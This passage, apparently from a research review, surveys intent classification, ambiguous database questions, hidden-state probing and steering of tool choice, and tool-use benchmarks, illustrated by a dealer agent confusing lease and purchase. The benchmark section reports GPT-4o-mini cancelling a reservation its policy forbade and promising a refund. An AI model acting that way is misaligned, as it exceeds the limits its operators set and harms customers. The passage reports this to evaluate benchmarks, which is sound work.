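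The confusion here is between labels with similar names rather than between near-synonyms in what users say. "Play some jazz" and "What song is this?" have little in common as sentences. Defining both labels in the prompt would probably reduce the error, but Ganesh and colleagues only propose testing this. Lamanov and colleagues found some evidence that the wording of labels matters. When they rewrote labels as sentences, such as "the user wants to book a hotel", accuracy on unseen labels rose from 69.8% to 75.0% on one dataset.

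The 41 models are small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the best got 71.8% of the MASSIVE requests right. Larger models also have trouble identifying intent. Ganesh and colleagues cite IntentGrasp, a 2026 benchmark built from 49 intent datasets, on which all 20 frontier models tested had F1 scores below 60%. (F1 combines the share of the right labels that a model finds with the share of its chosen labels that are right.) These scores don't show which labels the models confuse.

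A model can also score high because the test has no similar labels to confuse. On SNIPS, an older dataset with only seven intents, 32 of the 41 models exceeded 80%. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% on SNIPS but 25% on MASSIVE.

### When the label is at fault

Zhang, Lyu and Callison-Burch (2020), in *Intent Detection with WikiHow*, trained a classifier on how-to articles and then on requests to a digital assistant. On a Facebook dataset with 12 intents, including several about alarms, the classifier made 43 errors in 8,621 English test sentences. They read all 43 and concluded that the dataset's label was wrong in ten. For example, the dataset labeled "have alarm go off at 5 pm" as "Show Alarms", so the classifier's answer of "Set Alarm" was counted as an error, though it was plainly what the user wanted.

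The researchers judged another 28 of the sentences ambiguous, which together with the wrong labels account for 38 of the 43 errors. For example, the dataset labels "repeat alarm every weekday" as "Set Alarm" but "add an alarm for 2:45 on every Monday" as "Modify Alarm". Most readers would probably swap these labels. The researchers may have been more inclined to blame the dataset because they were judging their own classifier, but the examples support their judgment. Once a classifier is right 99.5% of the time, a further gain on such a dataset may only mean that it has learned the annotators' habits.

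Some of the ambiguity arises because the dataset leaves out context, such as which alarms the user already has. "Repeat alarm every weekday" is a request to modify an alarm if the user already has one for 7 a.m., and a request to set one if they have none. An annotator who sees only the sentence has to guess which is meant, whereas an agent could look up the user's alarms.

### When two labels should become one

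If annotators and classifiers keep confusing two labels, one option is to merge them. Ganesh and colleagues suggest reporting MASSIVE results with overlapping labels merged, alongside the original results. *DRAGON* (2026), a study of a program that assigns topics to software repositories, found that between 14% and 16.4% of the program's apparent errors become acceptable answers if label pairs above a certain similarity score count as equivalent.

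Merging two labels can never lower a classifier's accuracy. Accuracy rises by the share of requests on which the classifier confused the two, because those answers now count as correct and no correct answer becomes wrong. Merging all the labels into one would raise accuracy to 100% but make the classifier useless.

Suppose the dealer's classifier handles 1,000 requests and gets 900 right. Of its 100 errors, 60 are confusions between "lease" and "purchase", 30 are confusions between "price quote" and "price check", and ten are of other kinds. Merging the two price labels would raise accuracy from 90% to 93%, while merging the two contract labels instead would raise it to 96%, so the second merger looks better by accuracy. But if both price labels fetch the same number from the same database, the 30 price confusions cost nothing. If the 60 contract confusions consist of 40 unwanted purchases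 at $4,000 each and 20 unwanted leases at $2,000 each, they cost $200,000. If the contract labels were merged, another part of the system would have to choose between lease and purchase, and it could make the same errors without lowering the classifier's score.

A similarity score has the same weakness, because it measures how close two meanings are but not how much their consequences differ. "Lease" and "purchase" are both ways to get a car from a dealer, so a threshold loose enough to merge harmless duplicates might also merge those two.

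A better test is what the system does after each label. Two labels can be merged if they lead to the same action for every request, or if a slot already records the difference. *DialogVCS* (2023), which simulates the label conflicts that arise when developers update an assistant, splits the label "Flight" into one for requests that mention a time and one for requests that don't. If both start the same flight search, the split adds nothing, because the time slot already records whether the user gave a time. "Set Alarm" and "Modify Alarm" should stay separate even though annotators mix them up. If a user wants to move an alarm from six to seven and the system sets a second alarm instead, the first will still go off at six.

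Whether two intents are duplicates can depend on the system. `play_media` and `play_song` are duplicates if the assistant sends both to the same music player, but not if `play_media` can also rent a film.

### One sentence, several valid commands

All these studies assume that each sentence has one right answer. Other researchers collected sentences with several right answers, mostly questions that a parser translates into SQL, the standard language for database queries. In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata (2024) call a question ambiguous if it has at least two valid queries that return different results from the same database. Like the test for merging labels, this definition depends on what the commands do.

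AmbiQT, the first of the two main benchmarks, comes from *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (2023) and has more than 3,000 examples. It adds alternatives to existing databases, such as a second column or table whose name is a synonym of the first. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) points out that this puts the ambiguity in the database, while in AMBROSIA it is in the sentence. The near-synonyms in AmbiQT are often harmless. For example, a database may have "singer" and "performer" columns with the same contents, so a user gets the same names from either.

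AMBROSIA has 1,277 ambiguous questions about 846 databases, and the readings differ in one of three ways:

- **Scope.** "What activities does each gym offer?" may ask for a separate list for each gym, or only for the activities that all the gyms have in common.
- **Attachment.** In a request for screenwriters and editors on work-for-hire contracts, the contract condition may apply to both groups or only to the editors.
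- **Vagueness.** A question about who issued a financial product may be about the bank, the branch or both.

It leaves out single words with two meanings. Both benchmarks test whether a parser picks one reading of a sentence that has two without indicating that it made a choice. They therefore don't test for the related failure of confusing "lease" with "buy" when the user has clearly said one of them.

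In a 2024 study, Saparina and Lapata told models that a question might be ambiguous and asked for a query for each reading. The best model, Llama 3 70B, found only 30.7% of the valid queries for ambiguous questions, compared with 64.5% for unambiguous ones. It found every reading for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions, and GPT-4o did so for 0.4%.

The models also strongly favored certain readings. When Llama 3 70B found at least one correct query for a scope question, it chose the separate lists 83.5% of the time. For attachment questions, it applied the condition to both groups 98.2% of the time. A user who meant the less popular reading would usually get a wrong result that looked like a normal answer.

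Running the model again does not resolve an ambiguous request. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that repeated samples often don't differ, because models favor certain outputs and generate each sample independently. An agent that responds to "get me the car" with `purchase_vehicle` ten times out of ten has a consistent preference, but the user may not have wanted to buy a car.

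### Listing the readings before parsing

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, proposed that a system write out the possible meanings in plain language before it produces any query. Their example is "return the rating of each hotel", where "rating" could mean official stars, guest reviews or both. The method has three steps:

1. A language model lists every reading it can find. Usually these are the most obvious ones.
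2. A second model, trained for this purpose, looks at the question and the list and adds missing readings, or states that the list is complete.
3. A parser translates each reading into SQL. If two queries return the same result, the system can drop one as a duplicate.

To train the second model, they ran the queries for the first model's readings and compared the results with those of the known correct queries. When a correct query's results had no match, they treated its reading as missing and used it as a training example.

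The table gives the share of ambiguous questions for which each method found every valid reading.

| Method | AmbiQT | AMBROSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly for all the queries | 12.3% | 0.9% |
| Train a model to write all the queries | 63.2% | 0.4% |
| List the readings, then parse | 26.0% | 16.9% |
| List the readings, correct the list, then parse | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| List the readings, add missing ones, then parse | 53.2% | 18.8% |

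The model trained to write queries directly did best on AmbiQT, the source of its training data, but failed almost completely on AMBROSIA. It had apparently learned the patterns of one benchmark and little about ambiguity itself. Listing the readings helped on both benchmarks, but asking the model to correct its own list worsened the results because it threw out valid readings.

The comparison somewhat favors the new method because the direct methods used an 8-billion-parameter model throughout, while the listing methods used a 32-billion-parameter model specialized in code for the final step. With a 7-billion-parameter version of the code model, the full method found every reading for 40.2% of AmbiQT questions and 10.9% of AMBROSIA questions. The larger parser therefore explains part of the gain but not all of it. Parsing remained a weak point. Even when given readings written by people,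 the larger parser got all the queries right for only 49% of AMBROSIA questions.

More recent models also benefit from considering the choices before answering. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) tested Decide-then-answer, a method that first lists the possible interpretations, with Sonnet and GPT-Sol on 90 ambiguous and 60 unambiguous AMBROSIA questions per model. The share of ambiguous questions for which the method returned every reading was 28.9 percentage points higher than with a single answer, with no measurable loss of precision. A method that gives only one answer is easy to beat on this measure, but the steady precision matters because a system could return more readings simply by inventing them.

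Real requests may be harder to interpret than those in these tests. *ARCS* (2026) argues that each question in the existing benchmarks has at most one point of ambiguity, with two or three readings, and that the databases are artificial or altered to create the ambiguity. "Get me the car" could leave open which car, which contract and how to pay. Two possibilities for each would give eight readings.

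A system that answers database questions can also run every query and show the user all the results, so Saparina and Lapata do not penalize extra readings, arguing that users can ignore irrelevant ones. An agent at the car dealer can't sign both a lease and a purchase contract and let the customer ignore one. It can use a list of readings only before it acts, either to find evidence that rules some of them out or to ask the customer which one they meant.

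## How a language model gets from a verb to a tool

An agent that buys a car for a customer who said "lease" may be unable to tell "lease" from "buy", or it may distinguish them and still call the wrong tool. Teaching the model more about word meaning would help only in the first case.

### Telling close meanings apart

Word-sense disambiguation is a standard test of word meaning in which a model reads a word in a sentence and picks its sense from a dictionary's list. "Lease", for example, can mean renting a car out to someone or renting one from someone. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on English sentences. The best model picked the right sense 95.6% of the time, and the three leading model families were too close to rank. GPT-4o had scored about 83% on an earlier version of the benchmark.

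Some of the remaining mistakes may be matters of opinion. Three lexicographers independently reviewed the hardest items, and their agreement score was 0.537, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When the researchers merged fine senses into broader ones, both the lexicographers' agreement and the models' accuracy rose.

Philippov and colleagues describe their accuracies as a ceiling, because the test supplies the list of senses. The Word-in-Context task, which normally supplies no list, asks a model whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on this task with and without a list of possible senses. The largest model had 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The list raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 81.0% for broad senses and from 67.7% to 71.9% for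 fine senses. Guessing would score about 50%.

The models often erred by drawing distinctions that the human annotators did not. In one example, "club" refers to a social or sporting club in one sentence and to a decision-making body in the other. The annotators counted both as an organized group, so the expected answer was "same", but the model answered "different". Asking models to explain their reasoning first improved accuracy on broad senses by almost four percentage points but lowered it slightly on fine ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that explaining can lead a model to focus on small differences in context that do not change the word's meaning.

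Splitting one meaning into two is the opposite of collapse. An agent that tends to do this might treat "buy" and "purchase" as different instructions, but the tendency would not lead it to treat "lease" and "buy" as the same. However, both tests compare uses of a single word, whereas the car dealer's agent has to distinguish two words. The tests also check only the model's answer about meaning, and a model that answers correctly may not use the distinction when it chooses a tool.

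### Hidden states

Researchers study how a model gets from the verb to the tool call by examining the numbers it computes in between. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to these numbers. The list at a given layer is called the token's hidden state. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, has 34 layers, and each hidden state contains 2,560 numbers.

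Each layer has a part called attention, which gives each earlier token a weight and brings in information from those tokens. By the last token of a prompt, the hidden state can therefore contain information about the tool list, the car and the verb. After the last layer, the model converts this state into a score for every possible next token. If the next token begins a tool's name, the model chooses between `lease_vehicle` and `purchase_vehicle` based on these scores.

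Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, so studies that do this use models with freely available weights. Most of the models studied are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### Building a vector for each tool

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, developed a way to estimate from the hidden state which tool a request needs, before the model writes anything. The method has five steps:

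1. For each tool, collect two or three example requests that should call it.
2. Run the model on each example with the tool list in the prompt, and record the hidden state at the prompt's last token.
3. Average the recorded states for each tool. The result is the tool vector.
4. Record the hidden state for a new request at the same point, and compare it with every tool vector. The closest one gives the predicted tool.
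5. Subtract the second-highest similarity from the highest. A small gap is a warning that the model may choose wrongly.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors, or lists of numbers, point in the same direction. For a hidden state *h* and a tool vector *v*, it is *h* · *v* / (|*h*| |*v*|). The numerator is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Vectors that point in exactly the same direction score 1.

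Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Two lease examples give (4, 1) and (4, 3), so the vector for `lease_vehicle` is (4, 2). Two purchase examples give (1, 4) and (3, 4), so the vector for `purchase_vehicle` is (2, 4). A customer then writes "I'd like to lease A417", which produces the state (5, 1). For the lease vector, the numerator is 5 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 22. The lengths are √26 and √20, and dividing 22 by their product, about 22.8, gives a similarity of 0.96. The table adds a second, less clear request.

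| Request | Hidden state | Similarity to lease | Similarity to purchase | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like to lease A417" | (5, 1) | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| "I'd like A417 on monthly payments" | (4, 5) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The method predicts a lease for the first request and a purchase for the second. The gap for the second is small, which is a sensible warning because leases and car loans both have monthly payments.

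In the last layer of Gemma 3 4B, the states of two requests for the same tool had an average similarity of 0.972, compared with 0.924 for requests for different tools. The typical gap also varies between models. On a benchmark of similar tools, the median gap was 0.063 for Gemma 3 4B but only 0.0003 for Qwen 3 4B, an Alibaba model of the same size, so a threshold has to be set from each model's own results.

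### What the hidden state adds to the request

On a list of 15 clearly different tools, the nearest tool vector was the right one for 94% to 98% of requests. This doesn't show that the model had chosen the tool, because the hidden state might only reflect what the request was about.

On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of requests with known correct calls, a version of Gemma 3 4B not trained to follow instructions wrote the correct tool name for only 3% of requests, but the nearest tool vector was right for 75%. Wu and colleagues also tested a sentence encoder, a small program that turns a sentence into a single vector, and it got 81% right from the request alone, without the tool list. The wording of the request therefore contained the information, and reading it from the model's hidden state does not prove that the model was going to use it. The version of the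 model trained to follow instructions wrote the right name for 92% of requests, well above the 74% that its own tool vectors achieved.

In part of another benchmark, MetaTool, each request comes with ten similar tools. The sentence encoder still picked the right one for 75% of requests. The tool vectors scored 72% for Gemma 3 4B, 43% for Qwen 3 4B and 77% for Llama 3.1 8B.

A further experiment tested whether the hidden state reflects the model's choice or only the request's meaning. Shuffling the tool list sometimes changes a model's answer to the same request, and an encoder that reads only the request cannot predict such a change. For the requests where this happened, the researchers checked whether the hidden state under one order matched the model's answer under that order or its answer under the other. Only Gemma's hidden state clearly reflected the choice at that point, matching the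 answer given under the same order 172 times and the other answer 75 times. Qwen's count was 76 each way, and Llama's was 92 to 80, which did not pass the test the researchers had set in advance.

### Changing the choice from inside

Altering the hidden state gives stronger evidence, because it shows whether the tool vectors affect the call. Wu and colleagues subtracted one tool's vector from another's and added a multiple of the difference to the state at the end of the prompt. In the two-number example, the purchase vector minus the lease vector is (−2, 2). Adding 1.5 times this difference to the lease request's state of (5, 1) gives (2, 4), which is the purchase vector, even though the customer's words are unchanged.

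They tested eight models with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters on all 210 ordered pairs from the list of 15 tools. With the change, each model named the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, compared with at most 1% without it. On three of the models, random changes of the same size made the model name the target in at most three pairs.

Most of these tests changed the last layer, where a change affects only the first token the model writes. The model then completes the rest of the tool's name from the original prompt. If a dealer's tools were called `vehicle_lease` and `vehicle_purchase`, pushing the model toward the purchase tool would only make it write "vehicle", which it was going to write anyway. In a test with BFCL tools, the change switched between 41% and 75% of calls when the two names began with different words, and none when they began with the same word.

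A change at the last layer could therefore work just by raising a word's score. To test whether the tool vectors capture more than that, the researchers compared them with a change designed only to raise the target name's score. Near the last layer, the score-raising change did at least as well. In the middle layers, the tool vectors did better on all three models tested, and they kept 92% to 100% of their effect after the researchers removed the part that raised the names' scores. The models had therefore begun to select a tool before the last layer.

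### Tools with nearly the same meaning

An appendix reports how this worked for 12 pairs of tools, several of them near-synonyms. For each of six pairs, the table gives the similarity of the two tool vectors and the number of successful switches in four trials.

| Switch | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `book_flight` to `cancel_flight` | 0.915, 4 of 4 | 0.772, 4 of 4 | 0.908, 2 of 4 |
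| `find_flights` to `search_flights` | 0.989, 2 of 4 | 0.973, 3 of 4 | 0.993, 2 of 4 |
| `search_web` to `lookup_online` | 0.980, 2 of 4 | 0.990, 2 of 4 | 0.988, 2 of 4 |
| `get_weather` to `fetch_weather` | 0.997, 2 of 4 | 0.970, 2 of 4 | 0.989, 2 of 4 |
| `play_song` to `play_track` | 0.984, 0 of 4 | 0.946, 0 of 4 | 0.989, 2 of 4 |
| `send_email` to `send_message` | 0.960, 0 of 4 | 0.894, 0 of 4 | 0.977, 0 of 4 |

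Wu and colleagues conclude that pairs with similar vectors tend to be harder to switch. The shared first words "send" and "play" may explain part of the failure in the last two rows, but not the mixed results for `search_web` and `lookup_online`, which have no word in common. In a larger test on MetaTool's similar tools, switching also succeeded less often for pairs with more similar vectors. It worked for 47% to 57% of the most similar third of pairs and 67% to 84% of the least similar third.

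Confusing most of the near-synonyms in the table is harmless. For example, `find_flights` and `search_flights` return the same flights. Booking and canceling a flight is a better comparison for leasing and buying a car, because both actions concern the same object but have different consequences. The vectors for booking and canceling were further apart in all three models than those for finding and searching. This is mildly encouraging for the dealer, but the vectors for leasing and buying could be much closer together, because both are ways of getting a car, while booking and canceling are close to opposites.

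### The gap as a warning

Wu and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well a small gap predicts a wrong call. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong call has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen right call, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On BFCL, the AUROC was 0.74 to 0.79 across three models, though each made only 10 to 19 errors in nearly 500 calls.

Most of this result comes from how the test was built. Every BFCL request has its own short tool list, and many of the tools have no other example request. For those tools, the researchers built the vector from the tool description. On lists where only one tool had example requests, the gap was typically about four times wider, and the three models together made one error in 701 calls. A wide gap therefore mainly indicated an easy list. A rule that used no model and was based only on whether two or more tools had example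 requests scored 0.72 to 0.75. Among lists with at least two such tools, the gap scored only 0.51 to 0.63.

MetaTool is a fairer test because every tool has example requests and each model made at least 250 errors. There the gap scored 0.75 for Gemma, 0.80 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen. A similar gap, which a sentence encoder computed from the request and the tool descriptions, scored 0.73 or 0.74 for all three. Holding back the 30% of calls with the smallest gaps would have caught 56% of Gemma's errors, 59% of Llama's and 34% of Qwen's. But about half of the calls held back for Gemma and Llama, and two-thirds for Qwen, would have been correct, which matters if the agent has to interrupt the user for each one.

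The tool vectors are also no substitute for the model's own choice. The researchers took the 10% of Gemma 3 4B's BFCL calls with the smallest gaps and switched each to the tool whose vector was nearest, which corrected one call and spoiled 19. On 20 simulated multi-step airline tasks, replacing the model's choice whenever the vectors indicated a different tool changed the success rate by between −30 and +5 percentage points across five models, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

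### When one verb decides whether to call at all

A model also has to decide whether a request needs a tool. Gong and colleagues studied this decision with pairs of requests in which changing a verb, such as "write" to "discuss", turned a tool call into a plain-text reply. Because they selected the pairs for this effect, the pairs can't show how often models miss the difference. But they also measured call rates on one set of programming tasks before the selection, and the type of verb changed how often models called a tool there too.

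The experiments mainly used Qwen3-8B and tested which parts of the prompt make the model more likely to call a tool. The table gives the average probability that the model's reply would begin with a tool call. The format template is the text that shows the model how to write one.

| Parts of the prompt before the request | Neutral verb, such as "handle" | Analysis verb, such as "discuss" |
|---|---|---|
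| Role instructions, tool description and format template | 84.9% | 0.4% |
| Role instructions and tool description | Below 0.0001% | Below 0.0001% |
| Role instructions and format template | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| Format template only | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The format template gave the model a strong default toward calling a tool, and the tool description made it more responsive to the verb. With the full prompt, even a vague verb such as "handle" usually led to a call. "Write" mostly left the default in place, while "discuss" suppressed it. To check this, the researchers switched off five of about 655,000 internal features, chosen from those that most strongly opposed a call. The share of analysis requests that led to a call rose from 3.0% to 25.5%, with the wording unchanged.

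This default might matter to a customer who wants only advice. If the dealer's agent had the same default, "Tell me about leasing A417" would avoid a tool call only if the wording were strong enough to override it. A verb like "sort out" might be too weak.

Gong and colleagues also averaged the difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of verb, much as Wu and colleagues did for tools. Adding this average to the state at layer 24 of 36 made the model start a tool call on all 200 test requests with an analysis verb. Subtracting it stopped the call on all 200 requests with a verb such as "write". The effect was weaker in long customer-service conversations with at least 16 tools, where adding the average started a call in 70.0% of the turns the model would have answered in text, and subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls. Gong and colleagues found the same general pattern in seven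 models with up to 24 billion parameters.

A simple classifier could identify which of the two kinds of verb a request used from the hidden states at layer 1, but the difference that controls the tool call built up mainly in layers 20 to 23. A model can therefore encode the distinction between the verbs early and still lose or override it before responding.

Another experiment varied the tool as well as the verb. When the prompt offered a tool for writing files, "write" led to a call in all 100 requests and "review" in only 4. When it offered a tool for submitting reviews, "review" led to a call in all 100 requests, but "write" also did in 34. In those 34 cases, the model began to call a tool that did not do what the user had asked. So if a dealer's lease tool is temporarily unavailable, a lease request may still lead the model to call another tool. The experiment recorded only whether the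 model started a call, and in general Gong and colleagues did not assess whether a model picked the right tool.

### Attention to the right tool, followed by the wrong call

A model can pick the wrong tool from a long list even when it gives the right one the most attention. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) tested whether too little attention to the right tool explains wrong picks by measuring how much attention each tool description received. Three models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters each handled 300 BFCL requests, and they chose the wrong tool in 198 of the 900 cases. In 80% of these failures, the correct tool's description received more attention than any other, compared with 21% expected by chance. In about 90%, it received more attention than the description of the tool the model chose.

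These failures would be less common in ordinary use. Chen scored each tool name as a possible continuation and took the most probable, rather than letting the models write their calls freely. The models chose the right tool 78.0% of the time with this method and 92.9% of the time when they wrote the calls themselves. At least two-thirds of the 198 failures would therefore not have occurred in ordinary use.

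Chen then compared ways of correcting the failures. All of them required knowing the right answer, so they help locate the fault, but a working agent could not use them without changes.

| Change | Failures corrected | Correct choices spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Put the right tool first in the list | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| List the right tool twice | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Raise the score of the right tool's name | 59.1% | 0.0% |
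| Increase attention to the right tool's description | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| Push the hidden state toward the right tool | 90.9% | 1.9% |

Changing the prompt helped much less than changing the model's internal computation. Chen concludes that the models fail at a late step, when they turn the available information into a choice. That may be right, but the table isn't enough to confirm it. Increasing attention to a wrong tool made the models choose that tool instead, so a large enough increase can produce the right or the wrong choice, and it can correct a failure without removing the cause. High attention to the right description is also ambiguous, because a model might need to process a description closely to reject it. And neither prompt change clarified the difference between two tools, as a better tool description would.

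Chen also used the attention measurements to choose a tool without knowing the correct answer. When a model's two best candidates had similar scores, Chen took whichever of the model's top three candidates received the most attention. This raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9% on BFCL, and by 8.5 to 12.6 percentage points on an artificial test whose tools came in groups of near-synonyms, such as `get_current_weather` and `get_weather_forecast`.

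The gain did not carry over to complete calls. When the arguments also had to be right, models forced to use the selected name scored 19.1 points lower than when they wrote the whole call freely. Giving them the selected name as a hint in the prompt raised the score by 1.8 points, which could have been chance. In a test with several steps, the selection rule lowered accuracy by 27 points.

### Where the choice could go wrong

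All three studies suggest that the network's later layers matter most. From about two-thirds of the way through Qwen3-8B's layers, Gong and colleagues could fully control whether the model called a tool. Wu and colleagues' tool vectors most clearly outperformed simple score-raising between about 50% and 70% of the way through. Chen found that extra attention to the right tool helped in the last quarter of the layers but hurt in the first half.

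According to Chen, the model has already identified the right tool internally and errors arise at the last step. Chen cites Wu and colleagues in support, but some of their results suggest that errors arise earlier. In about half of Qwen 3 4B's MetaTool errors (143 of 281), the hidden state at a layer about two-thirds of the way through was already closest to the wrong tool the model was about to name. Wu and colleagues chose this measurement after seeing other results, so it needs a fresh test. Some errors may arise early and others at the last step.

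None of the three studies tested a pair like lease and buy. Gong and colleagues built pairs in which only the verb changes, but one of the two correct responses is to call no tool. The other two studies, by Wu and colleagues and by Chen, had models choose between tools but scored each request separately, without pairing it with one that differed only in the verb. Their results therefore contain no collapse rate and can't show whether a model that wrongly buys would have bought whatever the customer said.

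To combine the methods, a researcher could give a model both tools and 100 minimal pairs about leasing and buying, then record its calls and its hidden states at every layer. For each collapsed pair, the researcher should be able to use the states to find where the distinction disappeared. If the "lease" and "buy" versions have nearly the same state from the middle layers on, the model lost the distinction early. If the states stay apart but both are closest to `purchase_vehicle`, the model kept the distinction but linked "lease" to the wrong tool. If each state is closest to the right tool and the model still makes the same call for both, the error occurs in the last step.

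The same test should be run on the sentence encoder. If the encoder can distinguish the two requests from their wording alone, a dealer could run it alongside the agent to check each tool call, without access to the model's hidden states.

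## How tool-use benchmarks test choices between similar tools

A car dealer choosing an agent would probably look first at its public benchmark scores. The best-known benchmarks would count using a purchase tool instead of a lease tool as an error, but they combine all kinds of errors into one overall score. Several smaller tests make agents choose between similar tools, and some models make far more mistakes on these than when the other tools are unrelated.

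### Matching a call to a reference answer

BFCL, a Berkeley leaderboard that tests models on requests with known correct calls, scores most single calls by their structure. A program reads the tool's name and arguments from the model's call, then checks the name and each argument's type and value against the reference. This avoids running thousands of tools to see what each call does, which would be slow. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) also name two obstacles to a standard test of tool calls: deciding when a call is valid, and finding varied functions from real use.

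Suppose the dealer added "Lease A417 for 36 months" to such a test. A call to `purchase_vehicle` would fail because the tool's name doesn't match the reference, and a call to `lease_vehicle` with 24 months would fail because a value doesn't match. The test would count each as one error, and would do the same for a harmless choice, such as `search_flights` when the reference answer is `find_flights`.

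The overall score also covers more than the choice of tool. According to *BFCL*, from the tracker LLM Reference, the current version gives 40% of the weight to longer tasks involving web search and memory, 30% to conversations with several turns, and 10% to recognizing that no available tool fits. Two sets of simpler requests make up the remaining 20%. An agent that chose a similar but wrong tool for one in 20 of those simpler requests, and got everything else right, would still score 99%. The best of the 56 model variants that LLM Reference tracks scored 77.5 in April 2026, so most of the points models lose must come from other parts of the test.

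### Comparing the final database

τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which the company Sierra released in 2024, tests whole customer-service conversations. A simulated user makes requests, and the agent has to follow a written policy and use tools that read and change a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. For the dealer, this method would catch an unwanted purchase contract regardless of which tool wrote it. But it checks only the result. An agent that signed a purchase, canceled it and then signed a lease would pass if the cancellation left no trace in the database, even though a real customer might have paid a fee.

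The successor, τ²-bench, adds telecom tasks in which the simulated user can change things too. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models at many providers, describes in *τ²-Bench* how it scores the airline tasks. After each conversation, a program runs the reference calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the agent's database. It then searches the agent's messages for any text the task requires, such as a total. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product.

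An agent therefore gets the same score of zero for very different mistakes. In one of OpenRouter's examples, GPT-4o-mini correctly moved five bookings from business class to economy but told the customer that this saved $14,965 instead of $23,553. In another, it canceled a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel and promised a $208 refund. This mistake is harder to correct than a wrong total because the seat may no longer be available.

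The same model refused that cancellation in another run and passed. On refusal tasks, an agent passes if it changes nothing, so one that turned down every request would pass them all. A pair of requests, one to lease and one to buy, doesn't have this weakness, because both call for a contract, so an agent that does nothing fails both.

Scores are much higher than in 2024, when GPT-4o, the best of 12 models, completed fewer than half of the retail and airline tasks (SiliconANGLE, 2024). By August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the retail tasks with 91.9%, according to AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, and it leads the telecom tasks with 99.3%, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*. The airline tasks remain harder. On November 20, 2026, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's airline table with 80.0%, but 39 entries were within five points of the top. An earlier copy of the table on Shopot lists Claude Fable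 5.1, a newer model, at 79.2%. The airline score is therefore weak evidence of which leading model is best.

Faulty tasks make benchmark scores harder to interpret. Princeton's page *Benchmark* lists problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Sierra has since released fixes for the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

Running each task only once can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *LedgerAgent*, ran each task four times. With ordinary tool calling, Kimi K2.5 succeeded in 57.5% of its attempts at the τ²-bench retail tasks but completed only 24.6% of the tasks in all four runs.

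### Putting similar tools on the list

A similar distractor is a wrong tool offered alongside the right one because its description is close in meaning. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of such tools. It has 400 tasks in which the user leaves out details, for example by saying "book that flight", and the agent has to find them in earlier conversations. In one experiment, the researchers offered the agent the right tool alone or with one or four distractors, picked either at random or for their similarity to the right tool. The table shows how often the agent chose the right tool.

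| Tools offered | Random distractors | Similar distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the right tool only) | 94.50% | 94.50% |
| 2 | 95.50% | 78.00% |
| 5 | 93.50% | 69.75% |

Over 400 tasks, the last row works out to 26 wrong choices with random distractors and 121 with similar ones. The agent made 22 errors with no distractor. The first similar tool added 66, and the next three together added 33. So even though the dealer's list has just two contract tools, its short length offers little protection.

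The experiment is limited evidence about near-synonyms. Its models came from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family, which is well behind current models. Because the requests omit details, some errors may come from failing to find the right memory rather than from confusing two tools. The most similar tool in a large collection may also do the same job as the right one, in which case choosing it would be harmless. *AppSelectBench* (2025), which tests the choice among 100 desktop applications, deals with this problem by accepting any application that can do the task.

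The agent often chose the right tool but got its arguments wrong. With four random distractors, it chose the right tool 93.5% of the time, but only 17% of its calls had the right tool and all the right arguments. With four similar distractors, that share fell to 14.25%.

### Decoys that reveal the reason for an error

In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested why models choose the wrong tool. They designed six kinds of decoy, called canary tools, each meant to point to a particular weakness when a model picked it. In one example, a user asked an agent to convert 5 miles to kilometers. The tool list included `convert_units` and a decoy, `advanced_convert_units`, which was described as having research-grade power. GPT-4.1 called the decoy, although the task didn't need that power.

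They tested eight models on 120 tasks, with the tools in three different orders. For each kind of decoy, the table gives the share of tasks including that kind in which a model called one at least once. The first column of figures is the average for six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2.

| What is wrong with the decoy | Example | Six commercial models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
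|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims power the task doesn't need | `advanced_news_search` | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
| Needs access that its description leaves out | `private_read_file` | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Covers only one special case | `get_forecast_mumbai` | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Has a reworded name and returns old data | `find_online` | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Is out of date | `news_search_2023` | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
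| Requires a key the agent doesn't have | `get_weather_v2` | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

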